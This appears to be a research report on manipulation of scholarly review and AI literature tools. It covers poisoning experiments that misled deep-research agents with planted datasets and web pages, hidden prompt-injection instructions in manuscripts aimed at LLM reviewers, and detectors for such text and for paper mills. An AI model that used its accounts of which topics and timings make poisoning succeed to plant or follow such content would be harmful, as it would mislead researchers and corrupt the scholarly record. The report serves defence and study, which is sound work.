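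The rate of false conclusions was 62.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31.3% for GPT-5.5, each running in its developer's own agent software. Datasets altered to reverse a finding misled the agents about as effectively as those altered to exaggerate it, so the agents' prior expectations alone do not explain the false conclusions. Some agents that found both the genuine and altered data criticised the methods behind the genuine version and accepted the altered one.

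This may be more harmful than a false paper. When a scientist publishes such an agent's work, the analysis can be correct given the data, but the false finding enters the scholarly record under an honest author's name, where it looks like independent confirmation.

### Laboratory collections and the live web

Some laboratory collections contain so few relevant documents that a planted one has almost no competition. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a benchmark of 2,681,468 documents, but its main test on that benchmark indexed only the 115 to 127 genuine passages that belonged to its 100 questions. With little more than one genuine passage per question, a planted text on the same question could hardly fail to rank near the top. A separate test added background documents. Even a large collection can lack most of the relevant documents. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation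 within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) found medical collections vulnerable to planted documents, but its version of PubMed was a random 2 million of 23 million abstracts. If ten abstracts in the full database answer a question, a sample of that size will contain fewer than one of them on average.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that most poisoning studies use much simpler retrieval than working systems do, and that attack success varies a lot with how a system divides documents into passages and re-ranks them. Many experimenters also write the planted text for a question they already know, whereas a real attacker can't predict exactly how users will word their questions or which searches a deep-research agent will run for each one.

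Two teams have worked without those advantages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran real web searches for 176 questions and altered the results before they reached the agents, to simulate someone adding a line to a page that anyone can edit. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. One agent received the altered text in 60.6% of runs and recommended the fictitious product in 30.7%, never without receiving the text. Selection of the altered text was therefore the main limit on the attack. On 460 questions based on posts in online communities about supplements, the agent recommended a non-existent compound 10% of the time.

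For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless claims on subjects with little or no existing coverage, such as a safety reason for painting small aircraft red, and published a page for each on the live web. They then questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted material appeared in 31% of the answers, including some that only listed the page as a source or warned about it. About 22% of the answers repeated the content without a warning.

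| Experiment | Models | What the system searched | Planted per question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korn, basic system | GPT-5-mini | 2.68 million Wikipedia passages | 1 passage | 31% false answers with ordinary prose, 82% with crafted text |
| Zhu, Li and colleagues | Three LLMs in two open-source agents | Search results with the document added | 1 document | False conclusion in 54.7% of reports |
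| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 (one of five tested) | Fixed collection containing the true records | 1 report | Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% |
| Gyevnár and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Open data platforms and the web | 1 dataset | False conclusion in 49.6% of runs |
| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | GPT-4o-mini | Live search results | 1 altered page | False recommendation in 30.7% of runs (one agent) |
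| Guerra and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Sonar Pro | Live web | 1 page | Planted material in 31% of answers |

None of these six experiments tested a dedicated AI literature tool, which could be harder to manipulate with planted documents than an open web search. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov say it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can add documents to a curated collection. A tool that searches only indexed journals would not have retrieved the web pages in the last two rows of the table, and one that ranks by citations would place a new paper low unless someone had bought citations for it. Existing products already differ widely in the sources they use. User-edited platforms supplied 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations on the 176 questions but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's.

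Filtering by venue protects much less against paper mills, because their customers pay to publish in indexed journals. The retracted papers that AI tools repeated without a warning had also all appeared in journals.

More capable models may not solve the problem on their own. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested three LLMs in two agents, and the LLM with the highest general ability score was the most easily misled in one agent but not in the other. All the models in the table date from mid-2026 or earlier, so the rates for current models could be higher or lower.

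### Why obscure topics are the weak point

A tool's chance of reading a planted paper depends more on how many genuine papers address the question than on the size of the collection. Consider a tool that reads the ten best matches, where a planted paper is no more likely than any genuine one to rank highly. If four genuine papers address the question, the tool is certain to read the planted one. The chance falls to 10% with 99 genuine papers and 1% with 999. Millions of papers on other subjects make no difference, because the tool would not choose them over relevant ones. The LLM is also more likely to accept a planted claim on an obscure topic, since it may be given no paper that contradicts the claim.

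Several results support the second half of this argument. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 solved 12 of 100 tasks when the false report was present. This rose to 63 when a single true report that stated the right answer replaced one set of indirect records, but GPT-5.4 still gave the false answer in more than a third of the tasks it had originally solved. A scientific question can be thinly covered in this sense even when many papers address related questions, if none of them answers it directly.

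Two of Korn's other systems had more evidence to work with than the basic one, and both gave the false answer less often. When faced with the crafted passages, the basic system gave the false answer to 81.9% of the questions, an agent that could search repeatedly to 43.8%, and a system that worked through whole articles, typically about 2,600 passages, to 24.4%. The last system also processed the text differently, so Korn could not tell how much of its improvement came from the additional genuine passages.

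Zhu, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the timing of exposure. Agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they encountered the false documents at the start of their research, and in 85.5% when they encountered them just before writing. Later searches probably turned up material that contradicted or crowded out the false claim. An agent would lose that benefit on a topic where further searching finds nothing.

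Guerra and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that planted pages can succeed where there is little else to find. Their test users gained little by asking sceptically. But these users asked about the planted claim itself, as someone who had already heard it would, and the study had no matching set of well-covered topics. The closest comparison was a single claim attached to a heavily reported news story, which succeeded in 11.1% of tests. That result is consistent with planted pages succeeding more often on thinly covered topics, but it comes from one topic, and the claim was deliberately absurd.

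Even good coverage of a topic does not fully protect agents. In the *DRNOISE* tests, agents usually gave the false answer even though two sets of true records were available. Gyevnár and colleagues also misled agents about hiring discrimination, which has a substantial literature. Their success rate varied by topic, from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for the effect of generative AI on people's motivation, a newer subject. They attributed the variation to the wording of the prompts and the agents' prior expectations, and did not measure how much genuine data each topic had. None of the experiments in this section varied the number of genuine papers on a question while keeping the planted document the same, so the size of the risk on obscure topics still has to be inferred.

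## How AI reading changes what manipulation costs and pays

A hidden instruction or a planted document can work well in the laboratory and still be a poor bet for the person who tries it. The AI may never read the text, and the person using the AI may ignore its output. A simple formula for the expected gain puts these uncertainties together and shows which part of the problem each defence acts on:

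expected gain = (chance that an AI reads the text × chance that the text sways it × chance that its output changes the decision × value of that decision) − cost of trying − (chance of detection × cost of detection)

The expected benefit of manipulation depends on several chances multiplied together, so a defence that halves any one of them halves the benefit. A penalty, by contrast, can apply even to attempts that fail, because hidden text stays in the file whether or not an LLM reads it.

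As an invented example, suppose the three chances were 40%, 50% and 10%. The author's expected gain would be only 2% of the value of an acceptance. If detection did the author as much harm as an acceptance does good, a 2% chance of detection would cancel that gain. If it did ten times as much harm, a 0.2% chance would be enough. These odds deter only people who have some idea of them, and the copied wording in the 2025 preprints suggests that some authors gave the matter little thought.

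### What the evidence supports for each term

The chance that an AI reads a manuscript depends on the field and even the journal. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts, while the *Journal of Financial Economics* bars them from uploading any part of a manuscript. Bans probably lower the chance substantially. At ICML 2026, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy reported using an LLM, about four times the share under the ban, although many reviewers were given the policy they preferred. Authors' own estimates of the chance also matter, and *Review Arcade* (2026) notes that they may now assume an LLM might review their submission.

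Swaying an AI reviewer helps an author only if the verdict would otherwise have been unfavourable. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that reviews generated entirely by an LLM gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and that their scores barely rose as the papers got better. Authors have less to gain from manipulating a lenient reviewer, but only because its verdicts are already nearly useless for judging papers.

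There is much less evidence on whether an AI's verdict changes what people decide. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions with similar topics, reviews and scores, in which only one paper had received an AI-assisted review. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if their scores were borderline. However, the study inferred AI use from the reviews, and the paired papers may have differed in ways the matching didn't account for.

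The randomised experiment at ICML 2026 found no such boost. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of 940 papers, each reviewed by people randomly assigned to the ban and people randomly assigned to the permissive policy. Average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.07. Acceptance rates were also nearly the same, as described earlier, but with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. If the permissive policy gave an AI-assisted review to an extra third of the papers, a boost of 3.1 percentage points for each would raise the overall acceptance rate by only about one point, which the experiment could easily have missed. The permissive policy also forbade reviewers to delegate their judgement. Although 36.5% of reviewers under it admitted to at least one forbidden use, the experiment provides little evidence about reviews in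 which an AI decides the verdict.

Decisions at ICLR 2026 followed human review scores more closely than AI ones. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI review. Accepted papers outscored rejected ones 82% of the time on the average human score and 71% of the time on the average AI score. Part of the gap probably arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is steadier than a single score.

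None of these studies involved manipulated papers, and neither did the AAAI-26 survey of committee members. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 sources and concluded that evidence of manipulation changing official decisions "remains limited". There is even less evidence for AI literature tools, because the planted-document experiments examined only the tools' answers, not whether anyone acted on them.

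An author can copy a hidden instruction for free, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that rewording an abstract can work even for an author who knows neither the model nor the review prompt. The cost of trying therefore no longer deters anyone, and a defence that adds a few dollars to it will achieve little.

### Who stands to gain

An author who wants one paper accepted has the most to lose, because the paper carries the author's name and a hidden instruction is close to proof of intent. Penalties should therefore deter hidden instructions well. They cannot deter flattering but truthful rewording, which breaks no rule. The only way to reduce the benefit of such rewording is to use AI reviewers that respond less to presentation or to give their scores less weight.

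A paper mill spreads its risk over thousands of manuscripts and can send a rejected one elsewhere, so a small improvement in the acceptance rate is worth more to it than to a single author. Its customers take most of the punishment because their names are on the papers. By the time a journal retracts a paper, the mill already has its money and the customer may already have the promotion. Penalties aimed at authors therefore do less to deter mills than measures that stop their papers before publication. Mills have an obvious motive to tailor papers to AI reviewers, but there is no good evidence yet that they do.

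Citation sellers hardly depend on AI readers, because their customers want higher citation counts for hiring committees and rankings. If AI tools rank papers by citations, bought citations also make papers somewhat more visible in AI answers, but nobody has shown that customers pay for this. If an institution stops rewarding raw citation counts, bought citations lose most of their value, whatever the AI tools do.

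AI reading changes the incentives most for a company or campaign that wants a claim repeated. It does not need to get past a reviewer, since a preprint or a web page may be enough, and it benefits more as more people ask AI tools about the subject. It may also have no scientific career to lose, so a retraction or conference ban would matter little. The most useful defences lower the chance that a tool selects the document or accepts its claim. Wang and colleagues found no study that traced a particular paper through a named AI system to a changed scholarly outcome. The bixonimania preprint comes close because a journal article cited it, but there is no evidence that a chatbot led the article's authors to it.

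### What an AI reader changes

Text that sways one human reviewer may not sway the next, but text that sways a model may influence every reviewer who consults it. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. They also found that one stock phrase appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews of unrelated papers, whereas the most common phrase in the ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

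Reviewers' private use of AI makes this worse because the editor cannot see it. If a fifth of reviews are fully AI-written and are spread randomly across papers, about 18% of papers with four reviewers would get at least two of them. The editor would count these as two separate opinions, though they may amount to little more than one.

AI also greatly reduces the skill and contacts that manipulation requires. Bribing an editor takes money, an introduction and an accomplice who may talk, while an inexperienced author can ask a chatbot for a more persuasive abstract. Papers are also easier to produce. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, according to Wang and colleagues, and submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Overloaded reviewers have more reason to use AI, which raises the chance that an AI reads any given paper.

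### Human review is manipulable too

People corrupt human peer review on a large scale, so it would be wrong to compare AI review with an honest and attentive human system. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* reports that an Elsevier journal has retracted 120 papers for coordinated manipulation of peer review, in issues run by guest editors. According to *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025), the publisher Frontiers retracted 122 articles over a network of authors and editors who reviewed one another with undisclosed conflicts of interest, and linked the network to more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers. Those 4,000 are candidates for investigation, not proven cases.

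Some editors also take bribes. George Washington University's *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar* summarises a 2024 investigation by *Science* that found payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed up with a paper mill. Research Professional News reports that the investigation identified more than 30 editors of reputable journals. Bribing an editor is expensive, but the probabilities in the formula are close to 1 because the editor makes the decision.

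Even a conference with anonymous reviewers is vulnerable to manipulation. In November 2025 a software bug revealed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 ICLR 2026 submissions. ICLR says that outsiders then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and that some authors and reviewers tried to collude. The organisers reset every score to its pre-discussion value and gave each paper a new area chair.

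An AI reviewer has no career to advance and no friends among the authors, and nobody can threaten it. Biswas and colleagues report that some respondents to the AAAI-26 survey valued the official AI review as a safeguard against malicious reviewers. An AI review could record independent criticism when human reviewers are colluding, although a corrupt editor could ignore it.

### Better reviews and shared mistakes

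King and Worthington provide the strongest evidence for AI reviewing. They used 124 draft papers that university faculty had sent to a Harvard-run service for advice before submitting them to journals, and 134 reviews by well-paid experts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which ones the AI had written. The AI reviews were rated better on every measure and contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether GPT-5.5 simply preferred AI prose.

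This is good evidence that AI can give better criticism than expert humans, at least when nobody is trying to mislead it. The authors had asked for advice, so they had no reason to manipulate the reviewer. The service also told its human reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, so the study doesn't show that AI makes better decisions about acceptance. King and Worthington also say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI. They cite a comparison of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, though that comparison may have used a weaker model.

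An AI reviewer's higher average quality can offset its correlated mistakes, depending on whether it joins the human reviewers or replaces them. Suppose a human reviewer misses a serious flaw 40% of the time and an AI misses it 20% of the time. Assume that humans err independently, copies of one model always err together, and a manipulated paper makes the model miss the flaw every time.

| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw | Same, if the paper sways the AI |
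|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Two humans and one AI | 3.2% | 16% |
| One human and two copies of one AI | 8% | 40% |
| Three copies of one AI | 20% | 100% |

In this example, each AI review is twice as reliable as a human one, yet three copies of the AI miss three times as many flaws as three people. Replacing one human with an AI halves the misses, and is still an improvement unless more than a quarter of flawed papers sway the AI. Adding the AI as a fourth reviewer to a panel of three humans could not increase the misses unless its praise made the humans less careful. The row with one human and two copies also matters because an editor may believe that this panel has three humans.

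The assumptions are deliberately extreme. Human reviewers share blind spots, and a correlation of 0.49 between AI scores is well short of perfect agreement. In the experiments, manipulated models still found some of the errors. Using different models would improve the results in the AI rows, but nobody has measured how often a text that sways one reviewer on a real panel sways the others.

### How official AI review and heavier penalties shift the terms

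Official AI review guarantees that an AI will read the paper, but it also lets organisers limit how likely manipulation is to succeed and how much it affects the decision. They choose the model, control what it receives, test it against altered papers and keep the logs. AAAI-26 also labelled its AI reviews and left out scores, so committee members knew how much weight to give them. A reviewer's private use of a chatbot is less certain, but the editor receives its output as the reviewer's expert opinion.

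A single weakness in an official AI review system would affect every submission. Such a system also may not stop reviewers from consulting their own chatbots, and no conference has tested whether it reduces that use. For now, the case for an official AI review is good when it supplements human reviewers and gives no score, but much weaker when it replaces them.

Heavier penalties can also deter manipulation, and conferences already have some. After the leak, ACL, which runs the main computational linguistics conferences, threatened anyone who exploited the leaked names with desk rejection and bans of several years. Raising a penalty helps only in proportion to the chance of detection, so doubling a ban that almost nobody incurs changes little. Severe penalties also do more harm when the evidence is wrong or when innocent co-authors share them, as they did when ICML desk-rejected 497 papers.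 A moderate penalty with a reliable check is therefore better than a harsh one with a poor check.

Changing one term may not be enough if authors and reviewers react to each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this as a game in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to please reviewers, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick judgement from surface signals. If *y* is the share of superficial reviews, the advantage of reviewer-pleasing work over exploratory research is α + β*y*. Suppose exploratory research is ahead by 2 units when all reviews are careful (α = −2) and behind by 3 when all are superficial (α + β = 3). Then β = 5, and authors do better by pleasing reviewers once more than −α/β = 40% of reviews are superficial.

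Reviewers have a similar threshold, because a flood of easily produced papers makes careful reading harder. When both groups are past their thresholds, each rewards the other's bad habits, and the effect of a small reform fades. Audits of reviews and rewards for careful reviewers can reverse the cycle, and even temporary support can have a lasting effect if it moves both groups far enough. Liu and colleagues used illustrative numbers, so a conference cannot use the model to determine which side of the thresholds it is on.

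## Detecting manipulation before and after publication

Penalties deter manipulation only if someone detects it. Publishers now screen millions of submissions, but they usually report how many papers their tools process, which is not evidence that the tools work.

### Four tests of a detector

A credible detector needs a miss rate, the share of manipulated papers it lets through, measured on papers its developers did not use to build it. It also needs a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary honest papers, because these make up nearly everything a journal receives. Someone who knows how the detector works should have tried to defeat it, since authors and paper mills adapt. The cost per paper, including the staff time spent checking flagged papers, has to be low enough for a journal to screen every submission.

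When manipulation is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag more honest manuscripts than manipulated ones. Suppose 1 manuscript in 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 manuscripts, it will catch 95 of the 100 manipulated ones and flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. If an editor rejected every flagged manuscript, about 91% of those rejected would be honest.

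| Share of papers manipulated | Share of these caught | Honest papers flagged | True alarms per 100,000 papers | False alarms per 100,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 |
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 1% | 1,900 | 980 |

Detecting every manipulated paper would barely increase the share of flags that are correct, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce false alarms to about one per correct flag. The same detector's flags are also correct much more often when manipulation is common.

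A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if a person checks each flag before anyone acts on it. At five minutes a check, the 1,094 flagged papers in the first row would take about 91 hours. Five minutes is realistic for hidden text, because the checker only has to see whether the flagged words are visible on the page and what instructions they contain. Checking a suspected paper-mill product would take longer, because the flag may be only a resemblance to other papers.

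### Hidden text: comparing the page with the file

The most direct way to find a hidden instruction is to compare the text a reader sees on the page with the text that software extracts from the file.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that searches each block of extracted text for wording that resembles an instruction to an LLM. If it finds any, it makes an image of that part of the page, reads the image by OCR, and reports the block only if the suspicious wording is in the file but not in the image.

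Both conditions are necessary because searching for wording alone would flag every paper on prompt injection that quotes an example, and comparing against the OCR output alone would flag every word that the OCR misread.

Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents, of which 3,257 were papers accepted at ICML 2025. It flagged three of these papers, all wrongly. In two, the OCR had misread characters from non-English alphabets, and the third contained a passage in very small print. The false-alarm rate was 0.092%, although with only three cases the true rate could be from about 0.02% to 0.27%. At 0.092%, if 1 paper in 1,000 were manipulated, as in the example, there would be about one false alarm for each true one.

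The evidence on how often the tool misses hidden instructions is weaker. The tool caught all 113 real documents with such instructions that Murray had collected, including 65 CVs and 42 preprint files. But apart from the preprints that Lin had listed, Murray found the documents by searching Google for phrases typical of hidden instructions, and the tool looks for similar phrases. The result is good evidence that the tool recognises familiar kinds of instruction, but not that it would recognise others.

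Murray chose the ICML papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in some of them, but the tool found none. The authors may have deleted the text before the final versions went online, and three of the 3,260 accepted papers had already been withdrawn. The tool may also have missed some instructions. Running it on the original submissions would show which explanation is right, but that requires ICML's cooperation.

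Computing time is not much of an obstacle. The tool took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, so checking the 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026 would have taken about 20 days on one such machine, or a day on 20. At the measured false-positive rate, the organisers would have had about 23 false alarms to read.

### A harder benchmark

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tried to make such tests harder to pass by accident. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions, and matched each tampered file with a harmless variant of the same document. Their main detector combined features of the file's internal structure with the extracted text. On 2,919 files not used in training, it missed 2 of 973 tampered files but wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones, or 4%. If 1 paper in 1,000 were manipulated, that rate would produce about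 40 false alarms for each manipulated paper caught.

The 4% false-alarm rate is an average of two very different groups. Half of the clean files were the harmless variants, and the accuracy reported for the matched pairs implies that nearly all 78 false alarms were among these. The detector therefore flagged about 8% of the variants and almost none of the untouched originals. A journal's own rate would depend on which group its submissions resemble more, and nobody has measured that.

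A widely used filter for prompt injection caught only 25% of the tampered files when it received just the extracted text, because extraction discards the evidence that the words were hidden from readers. A simple model based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted it after finding that the model relied partly on artificial words their own generator had left in the files. A journal therefore could not use that score to judge how well the model would work on real submissions.

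They also left some families of hidden text out of the training data. The main detector still worked on several of them, but for one it ranked the tampered file above its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. All the files were one-page synthetic documents such as memos and worksheets. The researchers don't claim that the benchmark covers real-world PDFs or attackers who adapt.

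Neither study therefore passes the third test. This is a concern because Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, summarise earlier work in which most of 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks failed once testers adapted to them. Comparing the page with the file has a better basis in principle than judging wording, since text hidden from human readers must be in the file but not visible on the page. A working tool could still fail in practice.

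### Acting on a hit

Hidden text does not prove that the author meant to manipulate anyone. ICML and NeurIPS inserted hidden text themselves, so a conference that does this has to screen the file the author uploaded, not the copy it sends to reviewers. Murray also found a preprint whose hidden text would only have exposed a reviewer who used an LLM. ICML's rules allow that kind of hidden text, so someone has to read the text before accusing the author.

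Software that silently deletes hidden text protects an AI reviewer but destroys evidence of manipulation. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a journal system that strips some kinds of hidden text automatically but logs what it removes. If the stored text does not match the visible page, the system sends the file to a person, because the mismatch may indicate tampering.

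A check made only at first submission can miss instructions added later. In the Taylor & Francis case, the authors added the instruction in a revised manuscript. Checks can also be simple. According to Retraction Watch, Nick Brown opened the preprint he had found on SSRN and located the instruction with an ordinary word search.

### Why screening misses visible flattery

None of this helps against an abstract reworded to appeal to an AI reviewer, because the visible page and the file contain the same words. The tool Murray tested flagged none of the six real documents whose instructions were visible, which was correct because it is meant to find concealed text.

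A flattering abstract contains no instruction for software to detect. Searching for persuasive wording would constantly flag honest authors, because every abstract is meant to persuade, and it could not prove manipulation in the other cases. It is better to test the AI reviewer itself, as Yang and colleagues propose.

### Screening for paper mills

The visible text of a fake paper also matches the text in its file, so publishers have to look for other signs. Notman reported in *Chemistry World* in 2025 that Hindawi, a branch of the publisher Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 paper-mill articles in 2023.

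The best-known shared system is the Integrity Hub, which STM, an international association of scientific publishers, launched in 2022. It combines tools from publishers and outside companies, and each publisher decides what to do about a flagged paper. The Hub was screening just over 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024). STM (2025) reported 125,000 a month across more than 35 publishers, using 15 tools. By June 2026, the Hub was screening 200,000 a month across more than 50 publishers, using 20 tools, according to STM (2026).

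Both later reports give the same figure for suspected paper-mill submissions stopped, about 1,000 a month. That would be 0.8% of the papers screened in 2025 and 0.5% in 2026. The most likely explanation for the drop is that nobody updated the number, because the 2026 sheet still dates its data to September 2025, but the new publishers may receive fewer fakes or the mills may have adapted. AIP Publishing, which uses the Hub, describes the figure as based on "estimations from participating publishers", so it is not a measured detection rate.

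If publishers stop 1,000 of 200,000 papers a month, they wrongly stop at most about 0.5% of honest submissions, even if all 1,000 are honest. A tool that flagged 1% of honest papers would raise about 2,000 false alarms a month, so either the Hub's tools flag a smaller share or staff clear most of the flags.

Adam Day, chief executive of Clear Skies, which sells a paper-mill detector, told Notman that about one paper in 50 has patterns suggesting a paper mill. If the same were true of submissions to the Hub, 4,000 of the 200,000 would be suspect, and publishers would be stopping only a quarter of them. Day has an interest in a high estimate, and not every suspect paper comes from a mill. But mills often submit one paper to several journals, which would make the share among submissions higher.

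STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), based on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations, calls managing false positives "an area for further development" but does not measure them. It reports that one publisher screened more than two million submissions in eight or nine months and that some integrity teams have over 100 people. It describes checks at submission, during peer review, before acceptance (including a look at what changed during revision) and after publication.

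Springer Nature used nearly 60 AI tools on over 1.5 million papers in 2025, according to *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (2026), but some of these tools are for editorial evaluation rather than integrity checks. Cost figures are harder to find. STM charges publishers for the Hub by the number of submissions they receive, and the staff who investigate flagged papers probably cost much more than the software.

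### What the checks look for

Several checks rely on facts that an editor can confirm. For example, the Hub looks for duplicate submissions by comparing papers under consideration at different publishers, which no single journal could do. According to Notman, publishers estimate that about half of these duplicates come from paper mills. The rest presumably come from impatient authors, so a duplicate is a good reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that a mill was involved.

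Other tools compare a paper's images with those in earlier papers, or check whether its references exist, fit the topic or have been retracted. Reference checks have limits. The tools Badalova and Mayr tested flagged many real references, and most of the contaminated citations Tang and Cai found were made before the cited paper was retracted.

*Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes screening at one journal, *Frontiers in Medicine*. The publisher's system runs 60 checks before peer review, and in 2024 its integrity team made more than half of all rejections. The journal rejected 60 papers that used the US health survey NHANES. The editorial office made 53 of these rejections, 46 of them over integrity concerns. Of those 46, 19 were based solely on evidence that a paper mill had produced the paper.

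These numbers show how often the journal acted but not how often it was right. Mainous does not report how many of the 19 authors appealed, whether anyone re-examined the cases, or how many mill papers got through. He concedes that the system can't recognise a mill's new methods until people teach it to, so staff have to keep watching for changes.

### Tortured phrases and volunteer investigators

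One kind of screening, done largely in public, looks for signs of disguised copying. Some authors disguise copied text with paraphrasing software, which replaces words with synonyms even inside fixed technical terms. This produces "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". In 2021, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, released the Problematic Paper Screener to search for these phrases in a database of 130 million publications. Its list had grown to more than 7,500 phrases by September 2025.

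A single phrase is weak evidence. The most common entry, "surface region" in place of "surface area", had appeared in 42,500 papers, but it can be a normal expression in physics. To limit false alarms, the Screener lists only papers with at least five phrases. Volunteers then read these papers and post confirmed problems on PubPeer. Notman reports that journals have retracted more than 3,000 papers as a result.

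Those retractions are better evidence than a count of papers screened, because other people examined each case and agreed. They don't give a false-alarm rate, which would also require knowing how many listed papers turned out to be sound. The method also finds only text with these odd phrases, so it can't estimate how many fakes exist. Publishers have begun to look for such phrases before publication, including Springer Nature, which now checks submissions to its journals and books, according to *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025).

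Volunteers find problems that screening misses, and they publish their evidence, so anyone can check it. Some publishers now monitor PubPeer and treat even anonymous comments as allegations worth investigating. STM points out that a public accusation can damage authors whom an investigation later clears, while volunteers complain that publishers investigate slowly and reveal little about the outcome. Both concerns seem fair. Volunteers mostly work after publication, when other papers and AI tools may already have repeated a paper's claims.

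### The price of secrecy

Publishers keep the details of most paper-mill checks secret. Mainous says that *Frontiers in Medicine* withholds the signals it looks for because mills would probably use them to evade the checks, and Notman reports the same policy across the industry. This is a good reason, since mills have money at stake and can quickly rewrite a template.

But secrecy also means that outsiders can't test the tools. A university can't find out how often a publisher's system flags honest researchers, or whether it does so more often for authors from particular countries. An author whose paper is rejected or retracted because of a secret signal can hardly answer the accusation. Scancar and colleagues, by contrast, published their classifier's error rates. *The BMJ* published the study and called it "an important step" in an editorial, *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026).

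Publishers could release error rates without releasing the signals. To estimate false alarms, they could ask independent experts to examine a random sample of the submissions they stopped, mixed with ordinary ones. To estimate misses, they could count the papers that passed the same checks but that journals later retracted as mill products. This would undercount the misses, because journals have retracted few mill papers, but it would be better than no figure.

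One objection is that mills could use a miss rate for each publisher to decide where to send their papers. The Hub could avoid that by publishing a single rate for all its members.

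## Provenance records and the design of AI tools

Paper mills can get around a publisher's secret signals once they learn them. Provenance records, such as a verified employer or a signed file, are harder to evade. For example, a mill that knows a journal checks authors' employers still can't give an invented author a real employer. But a record can be accurate while the research is false, so AI tools also need to be designed to limit the harm a bad paper can do.

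### Who the author is

Most submission systems ask for very little proof of identity. STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* describes the traditional requirement as "often just a working email address". In *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*, Lloyd (2026) points out that clicking a link in an email proves only that somebody controls the account. A university address is better evidence, because the university had to issue it. Lloyd belongs to STM's working group on researcher identity and runs a company that sells identity services. Little has changed since the group began work in late 2023, according to Lloyd, and most editorial platforms still accept personal addresses.

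ORCID, a non-profit organisation, gives researchers a permanent identifier and an online record of their jobs, grants and publications. Researchers can fill in the record themselves, so the identifier alone proves little. The useful entries are what ORCID calls trust markers, which mostly come from universities, funders and publishers that have confirmed the information. Only ORCID's member organisations can add them. ORCID had 1,518 members in December 2025, compared with 10.65 million researchers active each year.

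SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) analysed the 12.9 million affiliations in ORCID's public data for 2024. Institutions had confirmed 316,085 of them (2.5%), and researchers had entered almost all the rest. The confirmed share was 1.71% at institutions in the top quarter of SCImago's ranking and 0.24% in the bottom quarter. A journal that required a confirmed affiliation would therefore turn away nearly all researchers, and those at less prestigious institutions most often.

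Email domains may narrow the gap. ORCID now lets researchers show that they have a verified email address at a particular university without revealing the address. When it introduced the feature, before 2025, ORCID counted about 2.9 million active records with a verified institutional domain, roughly nine times the number of confirmed affiliations. But fewer than 5% of users had made their email addresses public, and existing domains took the privacy setting of the addresses, so most stayed hidden until their owners changed the setting.

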